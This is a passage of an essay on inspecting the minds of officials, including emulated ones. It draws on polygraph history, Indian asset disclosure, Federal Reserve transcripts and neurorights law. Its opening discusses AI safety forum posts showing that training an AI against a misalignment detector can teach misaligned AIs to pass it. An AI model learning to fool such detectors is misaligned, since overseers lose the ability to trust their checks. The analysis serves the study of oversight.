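Training changes a model thousands of times in response to its scores, whereas an inspection of human candidates rejects some and leaves the rest unchanged. We therefore can't conclude that a test catching 57 percent of liars would fill a cabinet with people who lie 93 percent of the time.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on a forum for AI safety researchers, shows how large the gap can be. In its example, a laboratory has many ideas for building an AI with good goals, but nine in ten of them produce one with bad goals. Its test passes 90 percent of good AIs and fails 90 percent of bad ones. Of a hundred AIs, nine good ones and nine bad ones would pass, so if the laboratory builds AIs at random and discards those that fail, the first to pass has a 50 percent chance of being good. If it instead trains an AI to pass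 the test, and passing is easy to learn, the chance probably stays at about 10 percent, because the bad ones learn to pass.

Human candidates seem to belong with the AIs that the laboratory picks at random, but another example in the post fits politicians better. Two people each want to give a million pounds to somebody who speaks French. One stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first person to translate it does speak French. The other puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, and the first person to claim it may have looked up the answer beforehand. An inspection law is like the poster, because candidates will know years ahead that the test is coming and roughly what it looks for.

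Human politicians will probably learn less from inspections than a language model would. A politician might undergo a real inspection a few dozen times in her life and receive only a pass or a fail. She can't try eight answers to the same question and compare the scores. That is a good reason for a government to keep detailed results confidential and to hold back a second, different test that nobody has practised on. Cundy and Gleave make a similar recommendation for language models.

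Some people adapt to a test by becoming more honest, so adaptation isn't always bad. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post about the laboratory, objects that training towards a test can produce a better result even if it makes the test less informative. It uses the odds form of Bayes' rule, in which the odds that someone who passes is honest equal the odds before the test, multiplied by the pass rate of honest people and divided by the pass rate of abusers.

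In the example of a thousand candidates, the odds that a candidate is honest are 9 to 1 before the test. Honest people pass 95 percent of the time and abusers 18 percent, so the odds for a candidate who passes are 47.5 to 1 (855 to 18). Suppose that after ten years everyone has adapted, and half of all abusers pass. If a decade of inspections has also discouraged or reformed enough abusers to raise the odds before the test to 25 to 1, the odds for a candidate who passes are again 47.5 to 1. Voters would be as safe as before, even though any study of the test's accuracy would show it failing.

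The reply also suggests that the timing of inspections matters. Tests of good character that work on children often fail with adults, who have settled values and know how to fake the right ones. If the same is true of officials, inspections that start early in a career might improve some people's values, while a first inspection at fifty might only teach a minister to hide the values she already has. This is speculation, and experiments on language models can't settle it, because it depends on how people's values change with age.

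According to the reply, the laboratory's ideas all come from the same few people, so if one fails, the others are more likely to be bad too. The same reasoning applies to political parties. If a party puts forward five candidates for interior minister and all five fail, the sixth may well pass, but voters should trust her less than they would have trusted the first.

Emulation makes choosing a candidate much more like training one. Keel's clan could make a thousand slightly different versions of her, run them all through its own copy of the inspection, and put forward one that passed. The commission would not realize that the clan had already used the same test to produce the candidate.

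## How officeholders have responded to inspection and disclosure

In December 1985 the American Secretary of State, George Shultz, said he would resign rather than take a polygraph test under a programme that President Ronald Reagan had just approved. The next day Reagan exempted him. This is the best-documented case of a senior minister refusing inspection. Polygraphs, financial disclosure and published transcripts reveal much less about a person than a readout would, but their history shows how officials respond to being checked.

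### The Secretary of State who refused

Reagan had first tried to expand polygraph testing in March 1983, after a series of leaks. His directive told agencies to change their rules so they could require employees with access to classified information to take a polygraph during leak investigations (Federation of American Scientists, 2012). Congress imposed a moratorium on expanded testing at the Defense Department, and CIA's *SECOM Report on Polygraph* criticizes another bill that threatened polygraph screening everywhere except at the CIA and the National Security Agency. In *The pros can beat a lie-detector*, the columnist Safire says that Reagan withdrew the order with an election coming up, and that Shultz had already made it known he would leave if he were no longer trusted.

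After the election, Reagan tried again. On November 1, 1985, he signed *Counterintelligence/Countermeasure Implementation Task Force*, a White House directive that adopted a policy of irregularly timed polygraph tests for "all individuals" with access to certain highly classified material. The tests would cover spying but not private life. A task force that included a representative of Shultz would work out the details.

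The order stayed secret until the press revealed it in December. Stars and Stripes (1985) reported an estimate that the order could affect up to 10,000 people, 4,000 of them in Shultz's department. But the government had so few machines and trained operators that it could test only a small fraction of them. An emulated inspector could be copied, so a government of emulations could not use such a shortage as an excuse for leaving people out.

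When reporters asked about taking a lie detector test, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said, "That wouldn't bother me a bit," but Secretary of State George Shultz said he would leave the minute anyone in the government told him he wasn't trusted. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Shultz Says He’ll Resign If He Has to Take Lie Test*, Shultz also argued that the machine can implicate innocent people and that spies and "professional leakers" can probably train themselves to beat it. The union for American diplomats agreed, noting that Larry Chin, a former CIA employee then accused of spying, had passed several tests. It wanted more background checks and counterespionage staff instead.

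After meeting Shultz, Reagan told reporters who asked about the polygraph test, "Neither of us are going to have to take it." According to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Exempts Himself and Shultz From Lie Test*, his spokesman now described polygraphs as a tool for cases where the government had evidence against a suspect, and said each agency head would decide how to apply the order. Nevill, in *Lies, damned lies, and polygraphs*, gives a slightly different version of Shultz's threat, in which he would take one test and then resign, but agrees that Reagan dropped random testing because of it.

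In *Diary Entry*, written that day, Reagan (1985) blamed the press for inventing a compulsory programme that covered cabinet members. The directive describes the policy as adopted "in principle", so he could fairly say that the procedures were not settled. But "all individuals" with access to such secrets would ordinarily include the Secretary of State.

The White House then dropped the matter. About fifty members of the public had written in, most of them taking a side, and John Roberts, then a young White House lawyer and now Chief Justice, drafted a standard reply. It explained that each agency would set its own policy, and that the CIA and the NSA already made agreeing to a polygraph a condition of employment. The memos in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *JGR/Polygraph* show that his superior decided to send nothing, because any answer would needlessly renew the controversy.

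Shultz used his discretion to protect his staff as well as himself. In 1987 Congress ordered him to start a polygraph programme for the State Department's security officers. His rules allowed tests only with the employee's consent, and only in three situations: late in an investigation, when an employee wanted to clear his name, or when he volunteered for work with an intelligence agency that required one. State Newsletter's *Shultz Speaks Out Against Lie Detector Tests for Employees* (1988) reports that he used the base-rate argument from polygraph research in testimony to a Senate committee. He also said that any use of lie detectors should apply to all employees, not just to one group called a security service.

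Voters who treated refusal as a sign of guilt would have been wrong about Shultz, as far as anyone knows. He gave his reasons in public, kept to them for years and extended the same protection to people far below him. But a minister with something to hide could make the same speech, and Shultz's example would make it sound more respectable. Reagan gave way at once, so nobody learned whether Shultz would have resigned or how many others would have followed him.

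An accurate readout of Marta Keel would answer Shultz's complaint about innocent people, but not his complaint about being distrusted. Inspection might feel less insulting if a government made it routine for everyone, but Reagan's order was meant to be routine too, and Shultz still took it personally.

### Scientists with other places to work

Weapons scientists also had some success resisting polygraphs. In 1999, after evidence suggested that China had stolen nuclear secrets, the US Department of Energy began screening about 800 people in sensitive jobs. According to *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Cumming 2007), a report for Congress, the department then proposed testing 3,000 people, and Congress raised the figure to 13,000. After some laboratory employees protested, the Energy Secretary announced that testing 800 would be enough. Congress responded by expanding the programme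 again, potentially to more than 20,000 people.

In 2006 the department stopped screening people without a specific cause, and coverage fell to between 2,000 and 2,500 people. The scientists' complaints were one reason, and the National Research Council's earlier criticism of the polygraph was another. The department kept some random tests, so "specific cause" did not always mean that someone was under suspicion.

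The National Research Council had warned that screening could drive away people whom the laboratories badly needed, or make those who stayed less productive. Such a selection effect is plausible, but protests don't show that people resigned. To measure it, researchers would need to compare hiring and departures in tested and untested jobs, and preferably assess how capable the people who left were. Without such figures, the episode mainly shows that employees who are hard to replace can bargain over inspection. Keel would have that advantage if she were the only person who understood the vote-counting system, but much less of it if the government held a saved copy of her that was willing to be tested.

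### Leak hunts and waivers in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration has used polygraphs on far more senior people than usual. In April 2025, FBI director Kash Patel told the bureau to start testing employees to find out who was talking to reporters, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (2025). A spokesperson said the leaks were serious enough to justify the tests.

Some of the questions seem to have gone beyond leaks. AlterNet relays a New York Times report that examiners and interviewers asked senior employees whether they had spoken negatively about Patel. An employee could do that without revealing a secret, so the question looks more like a test of loyalty to the director. In an earlier case of questions going too far, McClatchy Newspapers reported in 2012 that the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, had pressed its examiners to extract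 intimate personal details in tests meant to catch spies, and had sometimes paid bonuses to those who did.

A polygraph examiner has to ask questions to learn anything, so the employee at least knows what he is looking for. An inspector with Keel's readout could search it for contempt towards the prime minister without asking Keel anything, and she would find it hard to tell whether he had kept to the question about the election.

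While the FBI was testing its staff, some of its leaders apparently received waivers. ProPublica reported in November 2025 that Patel had granted them to Dan Bongino, then the deputy director, and two other senior employees. ProPublica could not establish whether Bongino had taken a polygraph or what the result was (republished in Defense One, 2025). The waiver might mean that he had failed, but a former senior official told ProPublica that he could have received it in advance.

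The FBI called the article reporting that Patel had waived Bongino's polygraph exam "riddled with falsehoods" and said that political appointees did not have to take polygraphs. The New Republic reported that four national security lawyers told ProPublica such appointees would not normally be exempt. Bongino said he had met every background check requirement for the job, but his statement did not explicitly mention the polygraph, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bongino slams ‘nonsensical’ report that Patel waived his FBI polygraph exam*. All these statements could be true if the person who sets the requirements can also waive them. Voters learn much less from a waiver than from a refusal, because they can't tell whether the official asked for the waiver.

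Patel has also denied ordering any tests, telling a Senate hearing in May 2026, "I don't order any polygraph tests" (quoted by the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker). McHardy (2026), in *Trump DOJ’s Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists*, says that Patel had more than two dozen current and former members of his security detail tested, along with other employees. An FBI spokesman declined to comment on whether Patel had ordered tests.

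High rank has not always exempted officials from polygraph tests. At the Department of Homeland Security, then-Secretary Kristi Noem ordered widespread testing, and even the acting head of the federal disaster agency reportedly had to take a polygraph. In November 2026 the Attorney General's chief of staff, Jordan Fox, called in political appointees from the Justice Department's main leadership offices. She told them there was a leaker among them and gave them 48 hours to confess, after which they could face polygraphs. McHardy, relaying Bloomberg, quotes a department spokesperson who defended the warning and said that leaks about investigations could endanger national security and public safety. It isn't clear from the reports whether any of the appointees has been tested.

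In these cases powerful people do get tested, but by someone more powerful who is looking for disloyalty. There is no sign that anyone below them or outside the government can demand the same of the people giving the orders. The idea that the powerful would exempt themselves therefore needs some refining.

### Fifty tests at the Pentagon

The largest recent round of polygraph tests on senior officials took place in August 2026, after reports that the war with Iran had left the United States short of missiles. Investigators tested about fifty officers and civilians on the Joint Staff, which advises the country's top military commanders. *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, 2026) reports that they were asked whether they had given journalists unauthorised information. Those tested made up roughly 3 percent of the staff, which numbers between 1,500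 and 2,000 according to *50 US Military Officials Face Lie Detector Tests Over Leaks* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

The US military gave high-ranking officials polygraph tests over information leaks, using its own investigators instead of the FBI, according to a CBS News report relayed by The Express Tribune's *High-ranking US military officials subjected to polygraph tests over information leaks* (2026). The report said that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Dan Caine, was not tested and that nobody failed the questions about leaking. The Pentagon's spokesman would not discuss the investigation but said that the Pentagon took leaks of classified information extremely seriously.

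Fifty passes are only weak evidence that the leaker was not among the fifty officials. If the test wrongly flagged 10 percent of honest people, the chance of fifty honest officials all passing would be about 0.5 percent (0.9^50). If it flagged 1 percent, the chance would be about 61 percent. So the examiners probably either set a very lenient cutoff or cleared people who had reacted strongly at first. By the model used earlier for polygraph screening, a test with an *A* of 0.80 that flags 1 percent of honest people catches only about 13 percent of liars. If the investigators had at first thought it equally likely that the one leaker was or wasn't among the fifty, then after fifty passes on such a test they should still put the chance that the leaker was among them at about 47 percent.

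In *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, O'Neill (2026) draws on 27 years at the CIA to call the tests more theatre than fact. The tests could still frighten people into keeping quiet, but they didn't stop everyone. The New Indian Express' *Top US military officials face lie-detectors in hunt over leaked munitions data* (2026) notes that the Times and CBS learned about the sweep from unnamed officials, and somebody evidently told Bloomberg about Fox's meeting too. Nobody can count the leaks that the threat of testing did prevent, so these cases are little help in estimating how much it deters.

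Officials may also respond by putting less in writing, so that less can leak. The earlier Pentagon disclosures included part of a document in which six four-star leaders formally dissented from extending large operations against Iran. An officer who expects such a document to leak, or to lead to an interrogation, has a reason not to write down the next objection. He can still hold it privately, but an emulated officer under inspection could not.

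### Candidates who publish their wealth

Financial disclosure gives better evidence about selection because it applies to many politicians at once and leaves records that researchers can compare. Since 2003, after Supreme Court rulings, candidates for national and state office in India have had to publish their assets, debts, education and any criminal cases against them.

The economists Raymond Fisman, Florian Schulz and Vikrant Vig used these declarations in *The Private Returns to Public Office* (2014). They studied candidates who ran in two elections, and compared how quickly winners and runners-up in the same constituency grew richer in between. Runners-up are a useful comparison because they are also ambitious, locally known and probably well connected, and in a close race, luck may have decided who took office. The winners' declared wealth grew faster, and the difference came mainly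 from those who became ministers.

This suggests that some ministers profited from office even though they knew they would have to publish their wealth again. It doesn't show that disclosure failed, since they might have taken more without it. It also doesn't prove corruption in any one case, because a minister may get good investment advice. Politicians can also put property in a relative's name, so the declarations could easily miss some gains.

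In *Financial Disclosure and Political Selection*, the same economists studied how the disclosure rule affected who ran for office. Indian states vote in different years, so the rule reached some state legislatures before others. By comparing legislatures, they could separate the rule's effect from nationwide changes. They report that disclosure made sitting legislators less likely to run again.

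One explanation is that people who had been making money from office left once the public could follow their wealth. But honest people may also dislike publishing what they own, especially where rich families have to worry about extortion. Some legislators may not have chosen to leave, since a party might drop one whose declaration looked bad. A legislator might also hand his seat to his brother and carry on much as before.

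The effect of a disclosure law on corruption depends partly on whether the officeholders who leave are corrupt or honest. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 80 legislators would normally run again, 16 of them corrupt, but only 65 run after a disclosure law. If the 15 who dropped out were all corrupt, just one of the 65 is corrupt, or under 2 percent. If they were all honest, 16 of the 65 are corrupt, or about 25 percent. Because the number of departures is the same in both cases, a researcher needs independent evidence about who was corrupt, and also about the people who replaced them.

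An inspection law would probably have the same two effects, but their sizes could differ. A bribe-taker can hide money with a cousin, but an inspector who can read his memory of doing it could find out. Honest candidates would also give up much more privacy. A person who doesn't mind voters knowing the value of her house may mind very much if a stranger learns what she thinks of her marriage. The Indian evidence is therefore a reason to expect an inspection law to change who runs, but it is a poor guide to whether the change would be for the better.

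### What central bankers said once the public could read it

A study of the US Federal Reserve bears more directly on mental states than research on wealth disclosure does, because it looks at how officials discuss their doubts. The Fed's interest-rate committee had long recorded its meetings so that staff could write the minutes, and most members apparently did not know that the transcripts still existed. In 1993, under pressure from Congress, the Fed agreed to publish the transcripts after a delay of about five years.

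In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used software that sorts words into topics to measure what each member talked about before and after the 1993 change. Other things changed around then too, so they compared newer members with veterans. Publication should affect newcomers more, because they still have reputations to make, while something else, such as a change in the economy, should affect both groups about equally.

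Each meeting had a discussion of the economy, for which members could prepare, and then one of what to do about interest rates, where they had to respond to one another. In the discussion of the economy, newer members began to cover more topics and cite more data. They seem to have done more homework. In the discussion of interest rates, they joined in less and stayed closer to the position of the chairman, Alan Greenspan. The researchers call the first effect discipline and the second conformity.

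To weigh better preparation against conformity, the study measured a speaker's influence by how far other members later took up the topics the speaker had raised. By this measure, newer members became more influential after 1993, which suggests that the better preparation outweighed the conformity. This is encouraging for supporters of inspection, but the study did not show that the Fed set better interest rates, and a speaker can influence a discussion without improving the decision.

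Keel might also prepare more carefully if she knew that people would read her mind during cabinet meetings. But she would lose the privacy of thought that the central bankers kept. A member with a half-formed worry about inflation could think it over in silence, raise it with a colleague in private, or wait until he had the figures to support it. Publication discouraged him from saying foolish things, but he was still free to think them. People usually have to consider many bad ideas before they find a good one, so conformity could do more damage if it affected what they thought as well as what they said.

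### When watching a decision makes it worse

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) models why an official might conform. In the model, an expert wants to look capable. The people she serves benefit from seeing the consequences of her actions, but seeing the actions themselves can leave them worse off, because she may then ignore what she knows and do what a capable person would be expected to do.

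In an invented example, a minister named Keel has to choose between keeping the police in their stations on election day and posting them at polling places. Keeping them in their stations is the right plan in 70 percent of elections, and posting them at polling places is right in the other 30 percent. Half of all ministers are able, and the evidence they gather always points to the right plan. The other half are ordinary, and their evidence points to the right plan 60 percent of the time. Neither Keel nor the voters know whether she is able or ordinary.

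This time her evidence favours posting the police. Allowing for the chance that she is ordinary, there is a 63 percent chance that posting them is right, so she should do it. But able ministers get evidence for the unusual plan only 30 percent of the time, while ordinary ministers get it 46 percent of the time, often by mistake. If voters know only that she chose the unusual plan, they will put the chance that she is able at 39 percent. If she chooses the usual plan, they will put it at 56 percent.

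Suppose also that voters have a one in four chance of finding out before the next election whether her plan worked. If it worked, their estimate of the chance that she is able rises to 62.5 percent. If it failed, they conclude that she is ordinary, because they assume that ministers follow their own evidence. The table shows how able she will look on average.

| Keel's choice | Voters can see only whether the plan worked | Voters can also see which plan she chose |
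|---|---|---|
| Post the police, as her evidence suggests | 47% | 39% |
| Keep them in their stations | 43% | 48% |

A minister does best by following her evidence if voters can't see which plan she chose, and by ignoring it and playing safe if they can. Ministers choose the right plan 80 percent of the time when they all follow their evidence, but only 70 percent of the time when they all play safe. When they all play safe, voters also can't learn who is able, because able and ordinary ministers behave identically.

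The problem goes away if voters are likely enough to learn the result. In this example, Keel does better by following her evidence, even when voters can see her choice, if the chance that they learn the result before the election is above about 51 percent. Prat similarly found that information about choices and information about results can work well together.

A full readout would let voters see her evidence as well as her choice. Until they learned the result, they would put the chance that she is able at 39 percent whichever plan she picked, so ignoring the evidence would no longer make her look better. But she could still protect herself by not gathering evidence. Suppose she loses her job whenever voters think she is more likely to be ordinary than able. If she investigates, there is a 38 percent chance that the evidence will favour the unusual plan and count against her. If she doesn't,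 and voters don't hold that against her, they have no reason to change their estimate from 50 percent. A minister in that position would avoid reading awkward reports and talking to people who might change her mind.

The same could happen with thoughts about abuse. If an inspector might mistake Keel's contingency planning for a plot, her safest choice is to avoid thinking about the subject. Her readout would then be clean, but the country would have a minister who didn't know how to protect the vote.

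One remedy is to delay disclosure, as the Fed does by releasing its meeting transcripts after five years. By then, readers can judge what a central banker said alongside what happened to the economy, which makes an unusual opinion less risky to express. A government could likewise seal Keel's readouts until the results of her decisions were known. That might work quite well for judging her competence, but if she was planning to ignore an election, the commission would have to open the readout before the vote.

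## Mental privacy and consent as a condition of office

If the electoral commission opens Marta Keel's readout before the vote, it will see much more than her plans for the vote. It may see what she thinks of her husband, whether she prays and how often she has wanted to resign. She could object that nobody is entitled to look, however accurate the inspector is.

### The rights she could claim

Freedom of thought is the strongest right Keel could claim. Ienca and Andorno (2017), in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, explain that international law treats it as absolute, like freedom from torture. Privacy is a relative right, which a government may limit for a legitimate purpose, such as preventing crime, if the limit is necessary and proportionate. A government might therefore be able to justify a readout that breaches only Keel's privacy, but not one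 that breaches her freedom of thought. An inspector could say that she is still free to think what she likes during a readout. Keel could reply that people can't think freely while they are being watched by someone who can end their careers.

Ienca and Andorno propose four rights to deal with brain technology. Cognitive liberty, as they use it, is mainly the right to refuse coercive uses of the technology. Mental privacy covers brain activity and the data recorded from it. Mental integrity protects people from unauthorised and harmful manipulation of their brains, and psychological continuity protects their sense of being the same person over time. Recording Keel would raise questions about her liberty and privacy. An inspector who also drugged or edited her could violate all four rights.

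They don't think mental privacy has to be absolute. They see good initial reasons to allow a brain scan without consent, since it is painless, if a court issues a warrant and there are reasonable grounds to suspect the person of a serious crime. The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe, whom they quote, would forbid even that and make the skull "a domain of absolute privacy". A warrant rule wouldn't allow routine inspection, because an inspector who screens a hundred ministers has no particular reason to suspect most of them.

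The law professor Nita Farahany, who wrote a book defending the right to think freely, told 80,000 Hours that neurotechnology could be the most empowering technology ever introduced or the most oppressive. Ienca and Andorno also quote her as saying that the law doesn't protect people from involuntary mind reading. Shen is much calmer in *Neuroscience, Mental Privacy, and the Law* (2013), where he argues that the US Constitution's limits on searches and compelled self-incrimination probably already protect suspects from forced brain scans. But he adds that these limits may not apply in the same way in other settings, such as employee screening and national defence, which are closer to Keel's situation.

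The protection against self-incrimination is narrower because it concerns criminal charges. American police can compel a suspect to provide physical evidence but not testimony. The European Court of Human Rights asks whether the evidence exists independently of the suspect's will, which some lawyers take to mean whether she has to cooperate actively. A human suspect has to lie still in a scanner, but an emulated one doesn't have to do anything, because the computer already holds the contents of her mind. Prosecutors might therefore argue that they can seize those contents as they would the contents of a filing cabinet. Ienca and Andorno find no clear answer, but they worry that reliable mind reading would leave people protected only against having to speak.

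Losing a ministerial post isn't a criminal penalty, so a government could make a readout a condition of the job and still keep the results from prosecutors. American law treats spoken answers similarly. In *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors couldn't use statements that police officers made under threat of dismissal.

### What courts and legislatures have decided

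American law gives a shop assistant more protection from lie detector tests than it gives a cabinet secretary. Under the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, most private employers may not require, request or even suggest a test, ask about the results of one, or punish a worker who refuses. Workers can't sign these rights away, except in a written settlement of a legal claim, presumably because Congress doubted that a signature from someone who needs a job shows consent. But the Act exempts federal, state and local government as employers, so it would not have protected George Shultz, who threatened to resign as secretary of state in 1985 over polygraph testing.

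The Supreme Court of India went much further in *Smt. Selvi & Ors. v. State of Karnataka* (May 2010), which dealt with polygraphs, interviews under a drug that lowers inhibitions, and an EEG test for familiarity with a crime. The judges held that nobody may force a person to undergo any of these, "whether in the context of investigation in criminal cases or otherwise". They counted the results as testimony, even when the person says nothing. They also rejected a promise to use the tests only for the worst crimes, since investigators were already using them with little regard for how serious the offence was.

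The judgment quotes guidelines from India's National Human Rights Commission that distinguish volunteering from being asked to volunteer. A suspect who asks for a lie detector test to clear his name may be volunteering. If the police tell him to take one to clear his name, they have tied the test to his freedom, and promising to release him is worse. Making inspection a condition of office resembles that promise, because the government is telling Keel to take the test if she wants the ministry. But a candidate who refuses doesn't risk staying in a cell, as a suspect does, and the judges didn't rule on conditions of employment.

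They had doubts even about willing subjects. A person in an ordinary interview can decide whether to answer each question, but once she agrees to one of these tests, she can't consciously control her responses. Indian courts therefore can't admit the results as evidence, even with consent, though they can admit other evidence that investigators find with the help of a voluntary test. Keel would be in a similar position. She could refuse to say whether she recognised the three districts in the police order, but the inspector would already have recorded that she did.

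In *United States v. Lorne Semrau* (2012), a psychologist charged with healthcare fraud tried to use brain scans as evidence that he had billed in good faith. The head of the lie detection company Cephos scanned Semrau, who passed a scan about one set of charges, failed one about another set, and passed a retest. The Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit upheld the decision to exclude the results. Nobody had properly tested the method outside the laboratory, and it could show only that Semrau was truthful overall, not whether any particular answer was true. The ruling was about evidence and didn't establish a right to mental privacy.

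The court also objected that the prosecutors hadn't known about the scans beforehand. If Semrau had failed, nobody would have heard about it. Politicians could likewise take voluntary inspections in private and publish only a pass. If a test catches 80 percent of guilty officials and its errors are independent, a guilty official has about a 49 percent chance of passing at least once in three attempts (1 − 0.8³).

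In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to require special legal protection for brain activity and the information derived from it. In 2023 the country's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, a company that sells an EEG headset, to delete the data of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the amendment. The court emphasised that processing brain data requires specific and informed consent, and it warned about surveillance and unauthorised reuse (Moreira and Vilaça, *Neurorights*, 2026). By that standard, a general consent form that Keel signed on taking office might not cover questions devised later. Critics doubt that the amendment adds much to existing rights to privacy and mental integrity.

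UNESCO's member states adopted a nonbinding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent and warns against using the technology to monitor employees' productivity.

By July 2026, Colorado, California, Connecticut, Montana and Vermont had laws on neural data, and a bill in Delaware was awaiting the governor's signature, according to Pluribus News. States have mostly done this by amending consumer privacy laws (Collins, *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*, 2026). In California, for example, consumers can limit a business's use of their neural data to what is reasonably necessary for the goods or services they requested (*State of Mind*, Risk Management Magazine, 2026). These laws target companies that sell headsets, so they probably wouldn't stop a government from inspecting its ministers' minds. They might cover a company that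 hosts Keel on its computers, if a court accepted that an emulation is a consumer with a nervous system.

### Whether taking the job changes anything

Supporters of inspection can argue that nobody has a right to run the police, and that Keel can keep her thoughts private by choosing another job. An interior minister asks millions of people to bear the risk that she is dishonest, including many who voted against her. People already give up some privacy in return for power. Indian candidates publish their assets, and the CIA hires only people who agree to a polygraph.

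If this argument relies only on the job being voluntary, it would also justify religious tests for office, which the US Constitution forbids even though nobody has to run for Congress. If freedom of thought is absolute, a government shouldn't be able to make giving it up a condition of becoming a minister. Opponents can also say that financial disclosure is a poor comparison, because Keel can sell shares that create a conflict of interest but can't get rid of a thought in the same way. Her readout would also reveal private information about people who never ran for office, such as a friend who once told her about an affair.

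The best answer to the point about religious tests is that Keel's religion has no bearing on whether she will leave office when she loses, but an intention to stay does. Voters already try to judge such intentions from speeches and gossip, which are much worse evidence. I find this answer fairly convincing, but it only supports inspecting her mind for intentions that concern the office, not for her thoughts about her marriage.

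Whether the condition is coercive depends largely on what happens to an official who refuses. A candidate who can return to a comfortable law practice has a free choice, even if she dislikes both options. A sitting minister whom a new law tells to submit or resign has a stronger complaint, because she took the job on other terms. An emulation who runs on the ministry's computers may have no other hardware to run on, so her consent would mean very little if refusing could lead to being switched off. A government that wanted real consent would have to guarantee her hardware and an income whether or not she agreed.

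Inspection could also keep out honest people with unusual private lives. A gay candidate from a conservative district, or a clergyman's son who has secretly lost his faith, has more to lose from a readout than someone with an ordinary private life. The cabinet might become more honest but also more conventional. Supporters can reply that one corrupt minister can hurt far more people than the few candidates inspection deters, and that elections already drive away people who hate scrutiny, though an election still lets candidates keep their thoughts private. A better reply would be to have inspections disclose less.

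### A bribe that Keel turns down

Suppose a printer who wants the contract for ballot papers takes Keel to dinner and mentions that his firm is generous to its friends' children. Keel's daughter is badly in debt. That evening Keel imagines taking the money. She chooses a bank account, works out which official might notice, and pictures telling her daughter that the debt is gone. After eleven minutes she is disgusted with herself. In the morning she gives the contract to a cheaper firm.

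She has done her job and now knows how somebody could corrupt her ministry. The disclosure rule the government has chosen determines what the public learns about those eleven minutes.

If the law discloses everything in an official's mind, voters can see that she refused a bribe. They can also see how carefully she planned to take it, and her opponents will probably broadcast the first ten minutes of her deliberation. The next person who wants to bribe her will know that she worries about her daughter's debts. One advantage of full disclosure is that a friendly inspector can't hide anything, but blackmailers and foreign spies would also learn what tempts a government's ministers.

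Under a narrower rule, an inspector would disclose only evidence of a settled plan. A plan might count as settled once Keel has stopped asking herself whether to take the money and is asking only how. She never reached that point, so a perfect inspector would report nothing. But a real inspector might mistake her thoughts for a settled plan, because for several minutes she was thinking only about how to do it.

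As an invented example, suppose that in one year 10 officials out of 1,000 make a settled plan to take a bribe, and another 200 imagine taking one in detail but decide against it. If the inspector spots 9 of the 10 plans and mistakes a tenth of the rejected ideas for plans, he reports 29 people, 20 of whom had decided not to take a bribe. Officials who had resisted temptation would be more likely to lose their jobs by mistake than officials who were never offered a bribe.

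The law would also have to deal with conditional plans. Keel might have decided to refuse this printer but accept anyone who offered three times as much. That probably ought to count as a settled plan, since all it lacks is a large enough offer. If she would accept the larger sum but has never thought about it, she has only a disposition, which this rule would not cover.

The narrowest rule, which a safe could enforce, discloses only a yes or no answer to a question fixed in advance. Suppose Marta Keel, a minister, spent an evening considering a payment for a ministry contract and decided against it. If the question is whether she has accepted or now intends to accept any such payment, the correct answer is no, and the public never learns about that evening. If the question is whether she has ever considered accepting one, the correct answer is yes, and it could end her career. An independent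 body should therefore write the question and ask every minister the same one.

| Rule | What the public learns about the bribe | What the rule can miss | Who sees her other thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose everything | She planned it in detail and then refused | Very little, if people can interpret the readout | Everyone |
| Disclose settled plans | Nothing, unless the inspector makes a mistake | A willingness to take a larger bribe that she hasn't thought about | The inspector |
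| Answer one fixed question | Nothing, if the question is about acts and intentions | Anything nobody thought to ask about | The inspector |

The fixed question seems the best rule for routine inspections. It would miss a plan to impound ballot boxes if it covered only bribes, but the independent body could add a question about elections.

A yes shouldn't be enough to remove her. The government could follow the Indian ruling by treating it as a reason to open an ordinary investigation and acting only on what that finds, such as a bank transfer. This would work well for bribes, which usually leave traces, but less well for an intention to ignore an election, because there may be no evidence outside her head until it is too late. In that case, the commission could take the vote count away from her ministry until after the election. That would protect the public without punishing her for a thought,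 although she would find it humiliating.

### Reading an old recording with a better decoder

Even the fixed question protects Keel only if nobody can later use the recording to answer other questions. A saved copy of her brain would take up about 100 terabytes, at one byte for each of its roughly 100 trillion synapses, and a government could easily afford to keep it.

Cathy Kipp, who sponsored Colorado's neural data bill, asked in KFF Health News what somebody could read from today's data "five years from now". If Keel agrees to an inspection about the election, nobody can tell her what a decoder will be able to find in the same file ten years later, so she can't give informed consent to later readings. Ienca and Andorno point out that others can access stored brain data without the person being present. A new government could search Keel's file for disloyalty after she retired, and she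 might never find out.

There are also good reasons to keep the file. If the inspector wrongly reported a plot, a better decoder might one day clear the official, much as DNA tests on old evidence have freed prisoners. The file could also show that somebody had bribed the inspector.

One compromise would be to encrypt the file and split the key between a court, the opposition and Keel, so that nobody could open it without all three. Keel could use it to appeal, and nobody could lawfully search it without her agreement. A dictator might still force her to hand over her part of the key, so deletion would be safer in a country where people fear a coup. Letting each minister choose wouldn't work well, because voters would suspect anyone who chose deletion, so the law would have to make the same choice for everybody.

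Deletion wouldn't protect her completely either. Bostrom and Shulman imagine an AI that could build an accurate model of someone's inner thoughts from their public behaviour, and so violate their privacy merely by thinking. For a minister, it could study thousands of hours of speeches and interviews. California's law excludes data inferred from non-neural sources, though Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* reports that some proposals elsewhere would include such data.

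### Whether a copy has agreed

Inspecting a copy of Keel spares the original an unpleasant experience, but the copy still goes through it. Bostrom and Shulman think that a sufficiently accurate brain emulation would be conscious. If so, a staged election defeat could frighten the copy, and she might very much want to avoid being deleted afterwards. Calibrating a decoder on 4,000 copies for an hour each would take 4,000 hours of the copies' lives, or about two years of full-time work.

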